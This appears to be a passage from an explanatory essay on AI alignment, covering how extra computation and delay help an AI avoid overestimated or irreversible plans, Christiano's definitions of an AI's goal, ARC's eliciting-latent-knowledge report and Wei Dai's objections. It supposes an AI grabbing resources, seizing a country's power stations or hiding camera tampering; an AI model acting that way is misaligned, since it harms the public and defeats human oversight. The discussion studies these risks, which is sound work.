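The plans with the highest estimates tend to be overestimated, so extra computation helps most when the AI uses it to check those plans. In the earlier example with 100 plans, where true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest estimate was worth about 1.8 on average. Suppose the AI can find the exact value of any plan it studies. If it studies the top two and takes the better one, the average rises to about 2.1. Studying the top ten raises it to about 2.4, and studying the other ninety as well adds only about 0.1.

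The AI can only improve its estimates of D, which it can do by running longer deliberations or looking for counterarguments. Whether this is worth the time depends on whether the AI can undo its choice.

Suppose each of the next ten years is worth 0.9 under a sound hospital reorganization, 0.3 under a flawed one and 0.6 with the clinics, and these values add up. The AI can replace the clinics later, but it can't reverse the reorganization. If it reorganizes now, with a 0.6 chance that the plan is sound, it expects a total of 10 × 0.66 = 6.6. It could instead open the clinics and spend a year on a check that is certain to reveal any flaw. If the plan is sound, the AI then reorganizes, for a total of 0.6 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.7. If the plan is flawed, it keeps the clinics, for a total of 6. The expected total with the check is 0.6 × 8.7 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.62, which is 1.02 more than the AI expects from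 reorganizing now.

A slower or less reliable check may not be. The next table assumes that the check never raises a false alarm and the AI reorganizes the hospitals if the check finds nothing.

| Chance that the check reveals a flaw | Longest check worth waiting for |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 5 years |
| 10% | 1.7 years |
| 0% | none |

Even a poor check justifies a fairly long delay here, because the clinics are a decent alternative and the reorganization is permanent. But a check that uses six-week deliberations belongs in the last row if the flaw never shows up within six weeks. Delay helps only if the AI's knowledge of D improves in the meantime.

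Readers of Christiano's 2012 essay worried about a long early period in which an AI has the right goal but doesn't yet know what the goal favours. One proposed the name "eventually-Friendly AI" for such systems. The AI would have no moral guidance at that stage, so it might pursue whatever is useful for almost any goal, such as resources, at the expense of things it would later discover it valued. It might use up everything within reach on computing D and never leave this destructive phase. The same reader thought designers might avoid this by including some technical understanding of human values in the goal from the start.

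Caution about irreversible acts would help with this, if it covers acts that other people can't reverse. An AI that takes control of a country's power stations keeps its own options open but removes nearly everyone else's. A contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK* would be happy with an AI that gives people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and whose actions preserve option value. On this view, people should also decide when and how AI joins in that process, without competitive pressure to deploy it. That pressure is the main practical objection to delay, because somebody else's AI may act during any pause to check.

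The AI is confident early on that D opposes torture, and probably also that D opposes burning down hospitals to make room for computers. The hard cases are acts that look harmless now but that the simulated person would eventually regret.

### A definition that is easier to estimate

Christiano later proposed a definition that requires less of the estimator. It appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that is mainly about how to train a model to give people the information it has. For example, a model that predicts camera images may have information showing that someone has tampered with the camera, even though the predicted images look fine.

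The later definition starts with a person today, who can judge what happens in the near future but not what matters in the long run. If the AI keeps this person safe, they can choose whom to trust with the next judgment, perhaps a slightly older and wiser version of themselves. That delegate chooses another, and so on. People far along the chain should understand enough to have opinions about the distant future, and the definition uses those opinions to score what the AI does now.

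Christiano gave two reasons for the change. An AI able to gain power might not be able to reason about the abstract computation in his 2012 definition. That definition also relied on people in circumstances very unlike real life, who might reach bad conclusions or simply different ones. The new definition uses predictions about people living in the real world, which AIs are good at making, and predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would need to make anyway.

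Wei Dai doubted the last point. The chain of delegates may lead to a person in a future the AI considers very improbable. An AI can gain power by predicting only the likely futures, so it may never have learned to answer questions about an improbable one. The estimator would again be working far from its training data.

Christiano replied that he wants the delegates to be very similar to the people who will really exist in the world the AI brings about, ideally indistinguishable from them. Like Dai, he is wary of very alien delegates because an AI would find them hard to reason about. He also pointed out that the AI reasons about later delegates abstractly and can't predict their particular statements. This reduces the problem only if the chain stays among familiar people, and a plan with unusual consequences could lead it to unfamiliar ones.

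Dai also asked how a distant delegate, busy with their own life, could advise on what the AI should do today. A copy of the delegate in a virtual environment could answer, but the copy would know that its situation wasn't real, a fault of the earlier definition. Christiano proposed asking people only what they want their own future to be like. If the AI can't give them that because it gathered too few resources years earlier, the definition gives a low score to the course of action that led there, and the AI chooses a different one.

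Christiano acknowledged that this could fail. Suppose a delegate realizes, thirty years from now, that the AI made a serious mistake in its second year. If the delegate reports this, the AI will avoid that course of events and the delegate will never exist, so some people would keep quiet. It wasn't clear to him how to handle this. Even if the AI predicted the delegate's silence perfectly, the resulting error would remain, so it would be part of D − V.

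The new definition should make the estimation gap smaller at each step, since researchers can observe how real people choose whom to trust and compare an AI's predictions with those choices. The chain as a whole is harder to check. The simulated person thought about the hospital plan for forty thousand years before noticing the flaw, so if each delegate handed over after a year, it would take forty thousand delegates to think about it for as long. Delegates with good AI advisers might find the flaw much sooner, but the AI would also have to predict whether they would.
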